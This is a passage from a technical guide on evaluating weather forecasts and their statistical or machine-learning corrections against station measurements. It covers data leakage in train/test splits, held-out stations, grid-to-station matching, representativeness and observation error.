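- Fit post-processing only to pairs whose observation had arrived, separately for each lead time.
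- Take the reference climatology from years before the test.
- Note the model version for every date and report scores separately before and after an upgrade.
- Test a correction learned on reforecasts on live forecasts, with the number of members it will have in use.

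## Choosing training, validation and test years

If a model learned from data from the test year, its retrospective forecasts can benefit from weather that occurred after their issue time, even if all their inputs were available at that time. Evaluators therefore divide the archive into separate periods for training, validation and testing.

A developer fits the coefficients or network weights to pairs of forecasts and observations from the training period. The developer uses the validation period to make other choices, such as which predictors to include, how large a network to build and when to stop training, and the test period to measure the performance of the chosen version.

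The final evaluation needs a test period separate from both the training and validation years. Suppose a developer fits ten versions of a correction to data from 2010 to 2014 and picks the one that scores best on 2015. None of the ten was fitted to 2015, but the chosen version scored best partly because it happened to suit that year, so its 2015 score is too good. In *WeatherBench* (2020), Rasp, Dueben and colleagues warn that repeated tuning can unintentionally overfit a validation period. Their benchmark, the predecessor of *WeatherBench 2*, reserves 2017 and 2018 for the final evaluation and leaves 1979 to 2016 for training and validation.

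### Why random days leak information

Testing on a random subset of cases, as researchers in many fields do, gives scores that are too good with weather data, because neighbouring days resemble each other. If a developer draws 70% of all days at random for training, 91% of the remaining days have a training day directly before or after them. A high-pressure system that fills a valley with fog on 10 January is often still there on the 11th, and the weather model probably makes the same error on both days.

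To get an idea of the size of the advantage, suppose that daily temperature anomalies at a station (departures from normal for the date) have a correlation of 0.7 from one day to the next and follow the simplest statistical model of persistence. Predicting today's anomaly from yesterday's alone gives an error variance of 51% of the total variance, and knowing tomorrow's as well reduces it to 34%. Random sampling turns part of the forecasting problem into this easier problem of filling a gap.

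Persistence also means that an archive contains less information than its size suggests. Forty years of hourly data contain about 350,000 samples, but Rasp and colleagues point out that if a new weather situation arises once a day, only about 15,000 of them are distinct. They advise using one long block for validation, and chose 2016.

Forecasts issued on different days can also share a valid time. A centre that issues a 15-day forecast every day makes 15 forecasts for noon on 20 March, with lead times from one to 15 days, and all of them are compared with the same measurement. If a developer randomly assigns issue dates to training, validation and testing, that measurement will almost certainly be a target in both training and testing.

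More flexible models gain more from such leaks. EMOS has four coefficients, so it cannot memorise the weather of individual days. A large neural network that receives the date and dozens of weather variables can come much closer to doing so. Testing on randomly chosen days therefore makes all trained methods look better than they are, especially the flexible ones, which can change the ranking.

### Alternating blocks of days in a Korean rainfall benchmark

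Kim, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark Dataset for Precipitation Forecasting by Post-Processing the Numerical Weather Prediction*, split their data in a repeating cycle of about four training days, two validation days and two test days. This design falls between splitting by random days and splitting by whole years. Their archive covers July and August of 2020 and 2021, the two months that bring most of Korea's rain. It contains hourly rainfall from 484 stations and one run a day of KIM, the Korean weather service's global model, with lead times up to 89 hours. Neural networks turn each run into probabilities of no rain, rain and heavy rain.

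Kim and colleagues do not split their data by month or year, because that could put different kinds of weather into the training, validation and test periods. Their archive is small, so validation and testing need larger shares than usual. They assign each run to a single period by its issue time, because all the forecasts in a run depend on the same initial state.

Giving the test days the same mix of weather as the training days removes a difficulty that the test ought to measure. Next summer will also differ from the summers in the training data, and the forecasts will have to cope with that difference. It is still reasonable to worry about different weather in the training and test days, because the archive has only 124 days, heavy rain accounts for 1.2% of the hourly readings, and rainfall differed greatly between the two summers.

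Assigning runs to sets by issue time separates their initial states but lets their valid times overlap. If the days of one cycle are numbered 1 to 8, the run from day 4, the last training day, extends to 17 UTC on day 7, a test day. The test runs from days 7 and 8 extend to days 10 and 11, which belong to the next training block. If the cycle is exactly eight days, about 70% of the hourly targets in the test runs are also targets in training runs. For most test hours, the network was therefore trained on the correct answer, paired with a forecast from another day that probably looked similar. Kim and colleagues also scaled the inputs by the minimum and maximum of the entire dataset, a smaller leak of the same kind.

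The networks improved the rain forecasts, raising the critical success index (hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms) from 0.26 for the raw KIM forecasts to between 0.28 and 0.31. The raw forecasts were not trained on the station readings, so the leak favours the networks by an unknown amount. The leak cannot explain why all three networks did worse than the raw forecasts for heavy rain.

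The effect is easy to look for. About 30% of the test hours have readings that were not training targets: hours 18 to 47 of the run from day 7 and hours 0 to 23 of the run from day 8. If the networks' advantage over the raw forecasts is much smaller in these hours than in the other test hours at the same lead times, the leak matters. Some leakage would remain, since these hours are still within a day or so of training data.

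With only two summers of data, a stricter design would train on one summer and test on the other, then swap them, each time holding out a block of several weeks from the training summer for validation. The scores would be noisier, but they would be a better guide to performance in a third summer.

### The boundary rule

The remedy for both problems is to leave out any forecast whose issue time and valid time do not fall within the same period.

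Suppose the training period ends on 31 December, the test period starts on 1 January, and the centre issues forecasts daily at 00 UTC. A 15-day forecast issued on 16 December is valid on 31 December, so 16 December is the last usable issue date for training. The forecast issued on 17 December is valid on 1 January and must be excluded from training.

| Lead time | Last issue date for training | First valid date in the test |
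| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 30 December | 2 January |
| 3 days | 28 December | 4 January |
| 15 days | 16 December | 16 January |

A developer who fits a separate correction for each lead time can use a different last start date for each one. If a model learns from whole 15-day forecasts, the last start date must be 16 December for all lead times, unless the developer leaves out the part of each later forecast that falls in January.

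The rule prevents two errors. If the 15-day forecast issued on 20 December were in the training data, the model would learn from a measurement made on 4 January, which belongs to the test set. If the same forecast were in the test set, the model would have trained on measurements from 21 to 31 December, made after the forecast was issued. *WeatherBench* avoids both errors because its last training target is 23 UTC on 31 December 2016 and its first three-day test forecast is valid on 4 January 2017.

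For totals and averages, the end of the measuring interval determines whether a forecast crosses the boundary between years. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, used 24-hour rainfall totals ending at 06 UTC. A one-day forecast of this total issued on 31 December runs until 06 UTC on 1 January, so it crosses the boundary even though 18 of its 24 hours are in December.

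When the test period comes after the training period, no gap between them is necessary. The weather of 1 January resembles that of 31 December, but a forecaster on 1 January would also have had the December data. If some training data come from after the test period, as when an evaluator leaves out each year in turn and trains on all the others, a gap of some weeks after the test period is a sensible precaution. Without it, the training data would include the first days of the following January, which contain information about the end of the test year that no forecaster could have had. Anomalies in sea-surface temperature, soil moisture and snow cover can persist for longer than a few weeks.

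The rule also shows why the blocks in the Korean benchmark are too short. It would keep 72 of the 180 forecast hours in each two-day test block, and none with a lead time beyond 47 hours. Blocks need to be much longer than the longest lead time. Whole years easily are, and they include every season.

### Fixed years

The simplest design uses separate years for training, validation and testing. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, compared eight correction methods at 175 German stations, using a 20-member ensemble that the German weather service ran from December 2010. They fitted candidate versions of each method to data from 2010 to 2014 and used data from 2015 to choose between them. They then refitted the chosen version of each method to data from 2010 to 2015 and scored it on data from 2016.

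Refitting adds about a quarter more training data, from the year closest to the test. A forecaster who had settled on a method at the end of 2015 would do the same. The drawback is that nobody has checked the refitted model before the test. This matters little for EMOS, but a neural network can turn out differently from one training run to the next.

Each forecast starts at 00 UTC and runs for at most 21 hours, so none crosses a year boundary and splitting the data by year needs no special care. However, two of the predictors are each station's average forecast bias and average coverage over 2010–2015. That period is correct for a test on 2016, but when using 2015 to choose between versions, a developer should calculate these averages from 2010–2014 only.

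Fixed years are easy to describe and reproduce, and every method is tested on the same weather. They are also often the only practical design for global machine-learning models, because few developers will repeat the training for every test season. Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) report in *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* that training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 specialised processors, and that the longest training stage of NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 took 78 hours on 1,024.

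Users may therefore never receive the model that was tested. Rasp and colleagues trained one version of WeatherNext 3 on data up to the end of 2023 and tested it on 2024, but the production version was trained on data up to 30 June 2026. The test score is evidence about the method, and the production model should do at least as well if more recent data help. But nobody can check this on 2024, because the production model's training data include that year.

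### Rolling windows

Training on a rolling window, such as the 40 days that Gneiting and colleagues used for EMOS, refits the correction for every issue date on the most recent forecast-observation pairs. Measurements from the test year enter the training data as the year goes on. This is legitimate because a forecaster in July can use measurements from June. The evaluator has to withhold only the data from after each forecast's issue date, not the whole test year.

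A 40-day training window adapts quickly to a new season or a model upgrade, but it gives a single station at most 40 forecast-observation pairs, many of them from similar weather. Its data are also about 20 days old on average, so the correction lags behind the season in spring and autumn. A 720-day window contains each season about twice and gives steadier coefficients, but it mixes summer errors into winter corrections and retains data from an old model version for up to two years after an upgrade.

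Flexible methods need longer training windows. Henzi and colleagues show this with simulated data for isotonic distributional regression, a method that assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. Its average CRPS was 2.5% worse than that of a forecaster who knew the true distribution when it was trained on 500 pairs, and 0.5% worse with 4,000. A method that assumes a smooth relationship, which was correct in this simulation, was only 1.3% worse with 500 pairs. Collecting 4,000 pairs from one station takes eleven years at one forecast a day, and real days are less informative than simulated ones because they are not independent.

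A third option combines a long archive with seasonal adaptation. For EMOS, Schulz and Lerch made twelve training sets per station, one for each calendar month. Each set contains that month and the months before and after it from all training years, so a correction for a day in July is fitted to every June, July and August in those years. This method did better than both a rolling window and a single fit to all the data. Schulz and Lerch note that this agrees with the results of Lang and colleagues (2020), a study they cite as evidence that long archives often give better corrections even when the weather model has changed in the meantime.

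A seasonal selection from a long archive is a good starting point for training, with a short rolling window as the fallback when the archive is short or an upgrade has changed the errors drastically. Möller, Spazzini and colleagues (2018) say in *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* that the best window length depends on the data, so it is one of the choices to make on the validation period. Trying windows of 20, 30, 40 and 60 days on the test year and reporting the best result means tuning the method on the test data.

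### Forward-moving tests with retraining

The most informative design repeats the whole procedure several times, moving to later years in the archive each time. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (Yi and Seo, 2026) uses this design for CLARA, a small neural network that forecasts temperature, wind speed, humidity and two measures of pressure directly from station observations. The main test covers 96 Korean stations and lead times from one to 48 hours.

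They tested it on eight seasons: the summers and winters of 2023, 2024 and 2025, the winter of 2025/26 and the summer of 2026. For each season they trained a new network on the preceding 23 to 29 months, setting aside the last 15% to adjust its predicted uncertainty. They required each sample's issue time and valid time to fall within the same period. This rule excludes few samples when lead times are short and seasons are long. At the 96 stations, the rule and missing data together removed at most four of the 552 combinations of issue time and lead time in a season.

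Each of these tests trains on the past and then forecasts the coming season, as a forecasting service would. Testing on eight seasons also shows whether an advantage holds in different weather. Retraining CLARA for each test is practical because training takes about two minutes on one processor core. However, the eight results are not independent, because consecutive training windows share most of their data and all eight tests use the same stations.

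The procedure can also overrate a method if the developer designed it with knowledge of the test seasons. Yi and Seo report that they chose the network's structure and settings using observations from 2024 and 2025, which overlap with four or more of the test seasons. They also looked at scores from the first six seasons when listing options for representing the pressure variables. They did not use either of the 2026 seasons for any of these decisions.

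The last two seasons are therefore the real test, and the first six are closer to validation. In the first six, CLARA beat four comparison methods in 142 of 144 comparisons on the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several variables. In the two 2026 seasons it beat all five baselines in all 60 comparisons, so its advantage evidently did not come from tuning on the earlier seasons.

Forward-moving tests are the best choice for corrections and small networks that retrain in minutes or hours. For large models, a fixed cut-off followed by one or two complete test years is a reasonable substitute.

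### How a test year becomes a validation year

A test year becomes less useful each time a developer uses its scores to change the model. Suppose a developer scores a model on 2024, finds its winter temperature forecasts disappointing, changes the network and scores it on 2024 again. The model has never trained on 2024, but the developer has used that year's scores to guide the change, so 2024 has served as a validation year.

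The bias grows with the number of versions tried. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good, but some happen to suit the test year's weather better than others, which gives each version's average CRPS a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5%. If these errors are independent and roughly normal, the best-scoring of the 20 will look about 0.9% better than it is, on average. The figure is about 0.6% for five versions and 1.3% for 100. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because versions that differ only slightly have similar errors. But developers often report improvements of 1% or 2%, and the bias can account for much of that.

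When many groups share one test year, published methods become adapted to that year over time, even if each group scores its final model on it only once. A group testing on 2020 has read in earlier papers which designs did well on 2020, and it builds on those designs.

Weather forecasting has an advantage over many other fields because each new year of observations can test models built before it began. Developers can fix the model, scores and stations in advance, score the new year once and report the results, whatever they are. If they then revise the model, they should treat that year as validation data and wait for the next one to test it. If waiting is impractical, they can at least report how many versions they scored on the test year, so that readers can judge the bias from repeated testing.

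### Drift after the training years

A model that does well in the first year after its training period may do worse in the fifth, because the climate warms and observing networks change. For example, it may assign too much probability to weather that has become less common. Studies of machine-learning weather models have come to different conclusions about how much this matters.

Chen and colleagues compared 10-metre wind forecasts from FourCastNet 3 and GraphCast with measurements at 12 stations in Northern Norway from 2016 to 2022. FourCastNet 3's training data ran up to 2016 and GraphCast's up to 2017. The reference was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The comparison used about 367,000 pairs, with lead times from 6 to 72 hours.

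All three models had their largest errors in 2020 and smaller ones in 2021 and 2022, so the errors did not grow steadily after the training years. This suggests that 2020 was a hard year to forecast. Chen and colleagues also ran the two machine-learning models back to 2010 and found no statistically significant difference in RMSE between training years and later years.

However, their comparison with HRES contains a small step. The table gives each machine-learning model's RMSE minus that of HRES, in metres per second.

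| Year | FourCastNet 3 | GraphCast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2017 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2018 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 2019 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2020 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2021 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2022 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In 2016 and 2017 neither model differed significantly from HRES. From 2018 on, HRES was significantly better than FourCastNet 3 in every year and than GraphCast in every year except 2021. A loss of skill outside the training years may explain part of this change, but probably not all of it. The gap for FourCastNet 3 should then have widened in 2017, its first year outside training, but it widened only in 2018, when GraphCast's did too. A change in HRES, which ECMWF upgrades regularly, would affect both gaps at once. The change is small, at most about 3% of an RMSE of 2.9 m/s.

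Landsberg and Barnes found a clearer problem with temperature. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of that study, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather forecasts for the northern winters of 2020 to 2025 were systematically too cold and resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

Both findings can be right, because the studies looked for different things. Temperature has a strong warming trend, so a model that leans towards the average of its training years will forecast temperatures that are too low in later years. Wind speed has no comparable trend. The Norwegian test was also not very sensitive to small changes in a model. Forecast errors grew only from 2.7–2.8 m/s at six hours to 3.1–3.2 m/s at 72 hours, so most of the error probably comes from fjords and mountains that a global grid cannot resolve.

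The choice of measure also matters, because a small bias is easier to detect in the average error than in RMSE or CRPS. Suppose a temperature forecast has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C and then acquires a cold bias of 0.5 °C. Its RMSE rises from 2.00 to 2.06 °C, a 3% increase that is too small to distinguish from the usual differences between years. The average CRPS of a normal forecast with the same spread also rises by about 3%. But the average error moves from zero to −0.5 °C, which is easy to detect over a whole winter at many stations.

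A bias of this kind can begin before the training data end. A model biased towards the average climate of 1979–2017 may already be slightly too cold in 2015. Comparing the last training years with the first years after them would then show little change, even though the bias keeps growing.

To detect drift, an evaluator should therefore plot the mean error for each season and year as well as the score, especially for temperature. The plot is easier to read if the reference stays the same over the years than if its operators keep improving it. Annual retraining on recent data should limit the problem, and forward-moving tests show whether it does.

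### When to hold out stations too

A service that forecasts only for existing stations does not need to hold any of them out. It can learn each station's peculiarities from past measurements and apply them the following year, and a test on unseen years at the same stations measures how well it does this. The wind-gust comparison and the main CLARA tests use this design.

To evaluate forecasts for places with no station nearby, such as a farm or a wind turbine, the evaluator must keep some stations out of training as well as some years. As Möller and colleagues explain, a developer can fit one set of coefficients per station or one set for all stations together. Only the shared set can be applied to a new place, but its score at the training stations may overstate its accuracy elsewhere, because a flexible model can identify a station by its elevation and surroundings and memorise its typical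 errors.

Three studies from 2026 do this in different ways:

- WeatherNext 3 learned temperature and dew point from about 5,000 airport stations and, in 2024, roughly 15,000 stations in regional networks. Rasp and colleagues kept a random 5% of these stations out of training for all years, and used only held-out stations for the 2024 station scores.
- Donner, Cattaneo and colleagues (2026), in *Observation Assimilation Transformer Probabilistic Weather Analysis from Sparse Station Observations*, present OAT, a network that estimates the current weather between stations from a gridded field and nearby measurements. They divided the stations at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and reserved the last 365 days for the test.
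- Sousa, Tebbutt and colleagues (2026), in *Earth observation embeddings are effective subgrid descriptors for probabilistic weather downscaling*, tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help a network to turn coarse weather fields into local values. They trained on 2010–2020, validated on 2021 and tested on 2022, with 15% of the stations in each of five regions withheld from training throughout.

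The choice of stations and the choice of years are independent, which gives four combinations.

| | Year used in training | Year not used in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Station used in training** | Measures the fit, and says little about future forecasts | Future forecasts at existing stations: the wind-gust comparison, CLARA |
| **Station not used in training** | New places in weather the model has already seen: OAT's validation | Future forecasts at new places: the tests of WeatherNext 3, OAT and the satellite summaries |

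Comparing the two cells in the right-hand column shows how much a model's accuracy depends on having been trained on the stations where it is tested. WeatherNext 3's errors were only a few percent larger at held-out stations than at training stations. That difference is small compared with its advantage over ECMWF's ensemble at held-out airports, where its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower at short lead times.

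OAT's validation data fall in the lower left cell, because the training and validation stations cover the same years. Donner and colleagues acknowledge that separate periods would be better, but say they wanted to use as much data as possible. They correctly argue that the test results remain valid because the test year is separate. But the overlap could have affected which version they chose. A validation station 20 km from a training station records much the same weather on the same day, so a version that has memorised those days may score better in validation. Such a version would do less well in the test year, and the published score would then understate what the method can achieve.

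### Near neighbours and assimilated stations

Random selection leaves most held-out stations close to training stations, especially in dense networks. Testing on them measures how well a model fills small gaps in the network, which may be a poor guide to how well it predicts in a region with no stations.

Donner and colleagues checked this by removing all stations in and around Switzerland from the training data. Their baseline is a network that corrects the ERA5 field from terrain and time of year without using current measurements. At randomly held-out stations across Europe, it reduced the mean absolute error in temperature from 1.31 to 1.25 °C compared with plain interpolation of ERA5. In the held-out region, both methods had an error of 1.70 °C, perhaps partly because the Alps are difficult terrain. For rainfall, the baseline's improvement carried over fully to the new region. Random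 hold-outs can therefore overstate how well a correction transfers, but not for every variable.

OAT did transfer to the new region, with a temperature error of 1.09 °C. But it received current measurements from 80% of the region's stations, so this result applies to a region that has a station network and no training history.

During the development of WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues noticed strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. They greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations per hour at random locations, with values interpolated from ERA5 or short IFS forecasts. Scores at the held-out stations did not get worse, but they could hardly have revealed the problem, because a random 5% of a network has the same geographical gaps as the other 95%.

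Sousa and colleagues tried a more realistic test for one region. They withheld all the Norwegian stations, then added them to the training data on a schedule to simulate a weather service building a new network. With the satellite summaries, the wind forecasts were better than interpolated ERA5 before any Norwegian station was added. A version given only terrain information did not reach the same accuracy even after six years of local data.

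A station can also influence a forecast without being in the training data. Weather centres assimilate many station reports into their analyses, so the gridded input may already contain information from a station that the developer has held out. Donner and colleagues note that COSMO, the high-resolution Swiss analysis they compare with OAT, may have used some of the test stations. That would have favoured COSMO, but OAT still had a slightly lower temperature error, 1.09 against 1.17 °C.

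Assimilation of a station's reports is not a problem when testing future forecasts for that station, because the centre will also assimilate its reports in daily operation. It does make the test somewhat too easy when the forecasts are meant for places without a station, because the analysis will not include reports from those places. This effect should be largest for estimates of current weather and the first hours of a forecast. Stations whose reports the centre does not assimilate, such as some in road or private networks, avoid this problem and give a better test if their data are good enough.

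The held-out stations should match the places where people will use the forecasts. If those places lie between existing stations, a random selection is adequate. If they lie in a region with few or no stations, the evaluator should hold out whole regions and report scores by distance to the nearest training station. Either way, the held-out stations should stay the same across model versions, because a station that has been used for training can no longer test how the model performs at new stations.

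## Matching a forecast to a station measurement

After choosing the test years and stations, the evaluator has to convert each forecast into a value that can be compared with a thermometer or rain gauge reading. Weather models predict values at grid points, typically 9 to 30 km apart, and stations rarely stand on one.

### From the grid to the station

The simplest method uses the forecast at the nearest grid point. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding points, giving the most weight to the closest. It suits temperature and pressure, which usually vary smoothly, but not rain. If a model predicts 8 mm at one of four equally distant points and none at the others, interpolation gives 2 mm, which the model didn't predict at any of them. *SEEPS4ALL* (Ben-Bouallègue, Prieto-Nemesio and colleagues, 2026), a set of data and tools for evaluating daily rain forecasts in Europe, uses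 the nearest point.

For a coastal station, the nearest grid point may lie over the sea, where temperature changes much less between day and night. A sensible rule is to use the nearest land point and drop stations that have none nearby.

Temperature also needs a height correction, because model terrain is smoother than real terrain and a valley station can lie hundreds of metres below the model's ground. The usual formula is

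T(station) = T(grid) − Γ × (station height − grid height),

where Γ is the lapse rate, the fall in temperature per kilometre of height. Suppose interpolation gives 4.0 °C at a model height of 1,250 m, the station stands at 850 m, and the lapse rate is 6.5 °C per kilometre, a common standard value. The height difference is −0.4 km, so the corrected forecast is 4.0 + 2.6 = 6.6 °C. In an ensemble, the correction shifts every member by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

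The real lapse rate varies with the weather. On calm, clear nights, cold air collects in valleys, and Sousa and colleagues cite valley floors 4–8 °C colder than slopes only tens of metres higher. The standard correction then warms the valley forecast when it should cool it. For their baseline, they fitted one lapse rate per region to the training data. After this correction, interpolated ERA5 temperatures still differed from held-out station readings by an average of 1.2 °C in East Asia and 1.7 °C in southern Africa. They did not correct wind for height, because local wind depends on more than elevation.

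If a developer fits EMOS separately at each station, the coefficient a already corrects for a constant height offset. A separate height correction therefore matters most for raw ensembles and for methods that share coefficients between stations.

The recorded station height must also be right. *Use of in situ surface observations at ECMWF* (Haiden, Dahoui and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from Bergen, Norway. In October 2017 the station's barometer was moved from 35.7 m above sea level to 12.0 m, but the processing software kept using the old height. The 23.7 m error corresponds to roughly 3 hPa, and three weather centres all saw the resulting bias in their comparisons.

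### Times, accumulation periods and units

A temperature reading describes one moment and should be compared with the forecast for that moment. Daily extremes are harder to match because a model that stores a value every 6 or 12 hours usually misses the coldest moment of the night, so its lowest stored value tends to be warmer than its true minimum. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) avoided this bias with GEM-2, a machine-learning model from the company Salient that predicts daily extremes directly. For competing models without such output, they estimated the daily mean and added the usual daily range from ERA5, so those models' scores partly reflect the quality of this conversion.

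Models often give rain as a total since the start of the forecast. If a forecast starts at 00 UTC on Tuesday and a gauge measures from 06 UTC that day to 06 UTC on Wednesday, the evaluator subtracts the 6-hour total from the 30-hour total. Haiden and colleagues point out that the measuring period differs between countries. An evaluator who uses midnight to midnight everywhere would put a storm at 03 UTC on Wednesday into the wrong day for this gauge, and a perfect forecast would then count as a miss on one day and a false alarm on the next.

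Wind gusts have no uniform definition. The World Meteorological Organization recommends reporting the highest three-second average, but even among stations that do, gusts can differ systematically by about 12%, depending on whether the three-second periods overlap.

Some unit errors are harder to spot than others. A temperature of 283 °C is obviously wrong, but wind speeds in knots mislabelled as metres per second are only about double the true values. A map of the mean difference between forecast and measurement at each station is a quick way to find wrong units, heights and coordinates.

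### Representativeness

A grid value represents the average over a grid box. If a shower drops 20 mm on one gauge and leaves three others in the same box dry, a forecast of 5 mm for the box and all four gauge readings can be correct. Meteorologists call the difference between the box average and a point measurement representativeness error. ECMWF's *Accounting for representativeness in the verification of ensemble forecasts* (2020) describes the size of this error with a probability distribution for each variable: a normal distribution for temperature, a normal distribution cut off at zero for wind, and a skewed distribution for rain.

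Where stations are dense enough, evaluators can average their measurements over boxes so that the observations and forecasts represent areas of similar size. Haiden and colleagues did this in Italy, using about 2,560 gauges spaced 11 km apart on average. Compared with single gauges, ECMWF's model predicted light rain too often in both winter and summer, by a factor of up to three in summer. When they averaged the gauges over half-degree boxes, the winter excess nearly disappeared, which showed that it was mostly an effect of scale. Much of the summer excess remained and was a real fault of the model.

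Representativeness error can also make a well-calibrated ensemble look underdispersed. Suppose an ensemble correctly predicts the box average with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The station's reading differs from the box average by an independent random amount, including instrument error, that also has a standard deviation of 1 °C. The variances add, so the readings scatter around the ensemble mean with a variance of 2 °C² and a standard deviation of 1.41 °C. If the station reports 12 °C, the PIT value is Φ(2/1) = 0.977 for the raw forecast and Φ(2/1.41) = 0.921 with the added variance.

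Over many days, the raw forecast's PIT histogram has the U shape typical of an ensemble with too little spread. The table gives the shares for this ensemble and for one with three times the spread, as might occur at a longer lead time.

| Ensemble standard deviation | Readings in each end bin of a 10-bin histogram | Readings outside the 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 °C | 18% | 24% |
| 3 °C | 11% | 12% |
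| Either, with the station variance added | 10% | 10% |

The effect is large for a narrow ensemble and almost vanishes for a wide one. Haiden and colleagues say that the scale mismatch dominates the evaluation of near-surface forecasts at short lead times.

If the forecast is an ensemble with no formula for its distribution, the evaluator adds separate random noise to each member, as the rank histogram section described for measurement errors. The size of the noise must come from independent evidence, such as differences between neighbouring stations. An evaluator who increases the noise until the histogram is flat has fitted a correction to the test data, so the flat histogram is no longer evidence that the forecast is calibrated.

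EMOS forecasts trained on station readings need no added noise, because the fitted coefficients c and d already account for the scatter of the readings. Part of the improvement of EMOS over a raw ensemble therefore comes from forecasting for the station instead of the grid box.

### Four ways to treat observation error

Ferro (2017) pointed out in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that when measurements contain errors, proper scores favour good forecasts of the measurements over good forecasts of the truth. This can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose forecast A has normally distributed errors with a variance of 1 °C² and states that variance, while forecast B has an error variance of 1.05 °C² but states 2.05 °C². Scored against the truth, the expected CRPS is 0.56 °C for A and 0.60 °C for B. Scored against measurements with an error variance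 of 1 °C², it is 0.82 °C for A and 0.81 °C for B, because B's stated variance happens to include the error variance of the measurements.

One response is to perturb the ensemble with noise, as above, so that it becomes a forecast of the reading.

Ferro corrects the score instead. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithmic score is, apart from a constant,

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

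Reading errors with variance ω² raise the average of (y − μ)² by ω², so the corrected score replaces (y − μ)² with (y − μ)² − ω². On average, the corrected score equals the score the forecast would have received against the truth. It is sensitive to the assumed value of ω². If the true forecast-error variance and the true ω² are both 1 °C², but the evaluator sets ω² to 1.5 °C², a forecaster gets the best average score by stating a variance of only 0.5 °C².

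Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, treat the observation as random and average the score over the values the truth might have had, given the reading. An earlier version, Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, gives the formulas for normal errors. For example, if the true temperature at this time of year has a mean of 8 °C and a variance of 9 °C², and the error variance ω² is 1 °C², then after a reading of 12 °C the truth has a normal distribution with mean 11.6 °C and variance 0.9 °C².

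This score has the same expected value as Ferro's, and Naveau and Bessac prove that its variance is never larger. In this example, if a forecaster issued a mean of 10 °C and a variance of 1 °C² every day, the variance of Ferro's score would be 38% higher. But the proof assumes a fixed forecast, and real forecasts change with the weather. Moving every unusual reading towards the seasonal average penalizes a forecaster who correctly predicted something unusual.

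The last option is to leave the score unchanged and only compare forecasts with each other. This works well for squared errors. If two forecasts have mean squared errors of 1.0 and 1.5 °C² against the truth, readings with an error variance of 1 °C² raise them to 2.0 and 2.5 °C². The difference stays the same, although the relative improvement shrinks from 33% to 20%. For the CRPS, the effect of measurement errors does not cancel exactly, as forecasts A and B show.

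The table applies all four options to a forecast with mean 10 °C and variance 1 °C² when the station reports 12 °C. The penalties are logarithmic scores without the constant. Penalties from different options are on different scales, so an evaluator must use the same option for every forecast.

| Option | Penalty | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the score alone | 2.00 | All forecasts face the same readings, and the errors of the readings favour none of them |
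| Perturb the ensemble | 1.35 | The evaluator knows the error distribution, and the errors are unrelated to those of the forecast |
| Correct the score | 1.50 | The evaluator knows the error distribution for a given true value, and the forecast has no influence on it |
| Treat the observation as random | 1.73 | The evaluator also knows the distribution of the truth |

The right choice depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who needs the temperature at the station will experience the local departure from the grid-box average, so the forecast should be judged on it. Only the instrument error is unwanted, and it is usually small for a well-kept thermometer, so it is reasonable to leave the score unadjusted. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a raw ensemble has the right spread for its own grid has to account for representativeness. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF had begun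 experiments of this kind with weather-balloon data by 2018.

### Quality control and its circularity

Stations also report plainly wrong values, for example because a sensor failed or someone made a typing error. ECMWF finds many of these by comparing each new observation with its own short-range forecast for the same time and place, as Dahoui, English and colleagues explain in *Behind every forecast* (2026). A large difference may mean the instrument is faulty.

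This works well for monitoring a network but is risky for choosing measurements for an evaluation. Haiden and colleagues warn that the verification data then depend on the model, and that the check removes some good observations. ECMWF accepted this drawback for weather balloons but kept its surface evaluation mostly free of such checks.

Rauba and colleagues trained GEM-2 on ERA5 and tested it against readings from stations around the world from mid-2023 to August 2025. They filtered the readings using the supplied quality flags and checks for sudden spikes and values that stayed constant for too long. They also removed statistical outliers relative to ERA5 at the same place. GEM-2 had a lower CRPS than the ECMWF and US ensembles for every surface variable and lead time. Using ERA5 to filter the readings weakens the station test's independence from the reanalysis, although Rauba and colleagues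 present the test as independent.

The effect of such a filter depends on how strict it is. Suppose two models have equally large, normally distributed errors at stations. Model A learned from ERA5, so its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with ERA5's, while Model B's are uncorrelated with them. Deleting all readings more than two standard deviations from ERA5 removes 4.6% of the data and lowers Model A's RMSE by 3%, but leaves Model B's unchanged. A limit of three standard deviations lowers Model A's RMSE by only 0.3%, so a loose filter has little effect on average scores in this idealised case. The filter would also help ECMWF's ensemble somewhat, because ERA5 comes from an older version of the same model.

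Rejecting observations that differ too much from ERA5 is more harmful for extremes. If cold air fills a valley, a station may correctly report −18 °C while ERA5 gives −9 °C for the grid box. The filter would then delete the night that mattered most to people in the valley. For rain, Haiden and colleagues note that simple checks are far more likely to reject large totals by mistake. Without checks, however, a few false totals of several hundred millimetres can create a spurious trend in the CRPS.

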